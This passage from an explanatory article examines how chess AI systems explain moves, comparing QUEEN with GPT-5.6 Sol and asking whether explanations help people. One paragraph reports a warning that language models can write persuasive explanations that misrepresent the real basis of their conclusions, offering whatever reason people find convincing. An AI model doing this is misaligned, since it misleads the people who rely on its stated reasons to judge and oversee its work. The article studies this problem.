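| AI judge's score for use of chess concepts, out of 5 | 2.76 | 3.61 |

QUEEN recommended better moves than GPT-5.6 Sol but gave worse reasons for them. Bhaskar and colleagues say that false claims about patterns on the board can pass from one round of training to the next. Stockfish can reject a bad move, but it doesn't check claims in the text, such as that the move traps a rook. The last row is the weakest evidence in the table because GPT-5.6 Sol was itself the judge.

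It's also unclear whether QUEEN explains Leela's knowledge or its own. In 1,000 positions with at least five good moves, QUEEN and Leela's network chose different moves 54% of the time. Bhaskar and colleagues take this as a sign that QUEEN doesn't simply copy Leela's choice and then invent a justification. But when the moves differ, QUEEN's text explains its own move and may reveal little about why Leela prefers another.

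Some information may be lost whenever a chess program's output becomes text. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) calls the resulting drop in performance "verbalization debt". It compares two versions of a language model that works with a chess program, one that receives the program's internal activity and one that receives its output as text. The second version did worse, and further training didn't help it on tasks such as writing commentary. A better description might have preserved more of the information.

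### Do explanations help people perform better?

A more demanding test is whether people perform better after reading an explanation. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) tests people on new problems, comparing those who studied only examples with those who also saw a machine's explanations. Earlier studies of this kind found that explanations in the form of logic programs, text or pictures could help, but this one concludes that explanations written by language models aren't yet good enough to teach people the strategy it tested. The grandmaster study also measured performance, but without a comparison group. The published evaluations of QUEEN don't measure whether its readers play better.

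Even an explanation that helps people may be false. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that language models can write persuasive explanations that misrepresent the basis of their conclusions. It argues that explanations should be tied to the evidence or experiment behind them. Otherwise a system could give whatever reason people would find convincing, like the human simulator in the vault example.

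People therefore learn different things from demonstrations, predictions and explanations. AlphaZero's bishop move to g5 is a demonstration, which can be strong or weak but not true or false. A player can learn to find similar moves without being able to state a rule. KataGo's estimate of a 55% chance of winning is a prediction, which people can score over many games, but it doesn't include a reason. An explanation adds a reason, which can be false even when the move is the best one and the prediction is accurate.

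Sometimes people can check the reason for a move as well. In one line that follows the bishop move, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. Schut and colleagues explain that this works because Black's pawn has moved to h6, which exposes the king. If the pawn is still on its original square, the same line loses for White, which supports their explanation. AlphaZero supplied the moves, but people had to work out the explanation.
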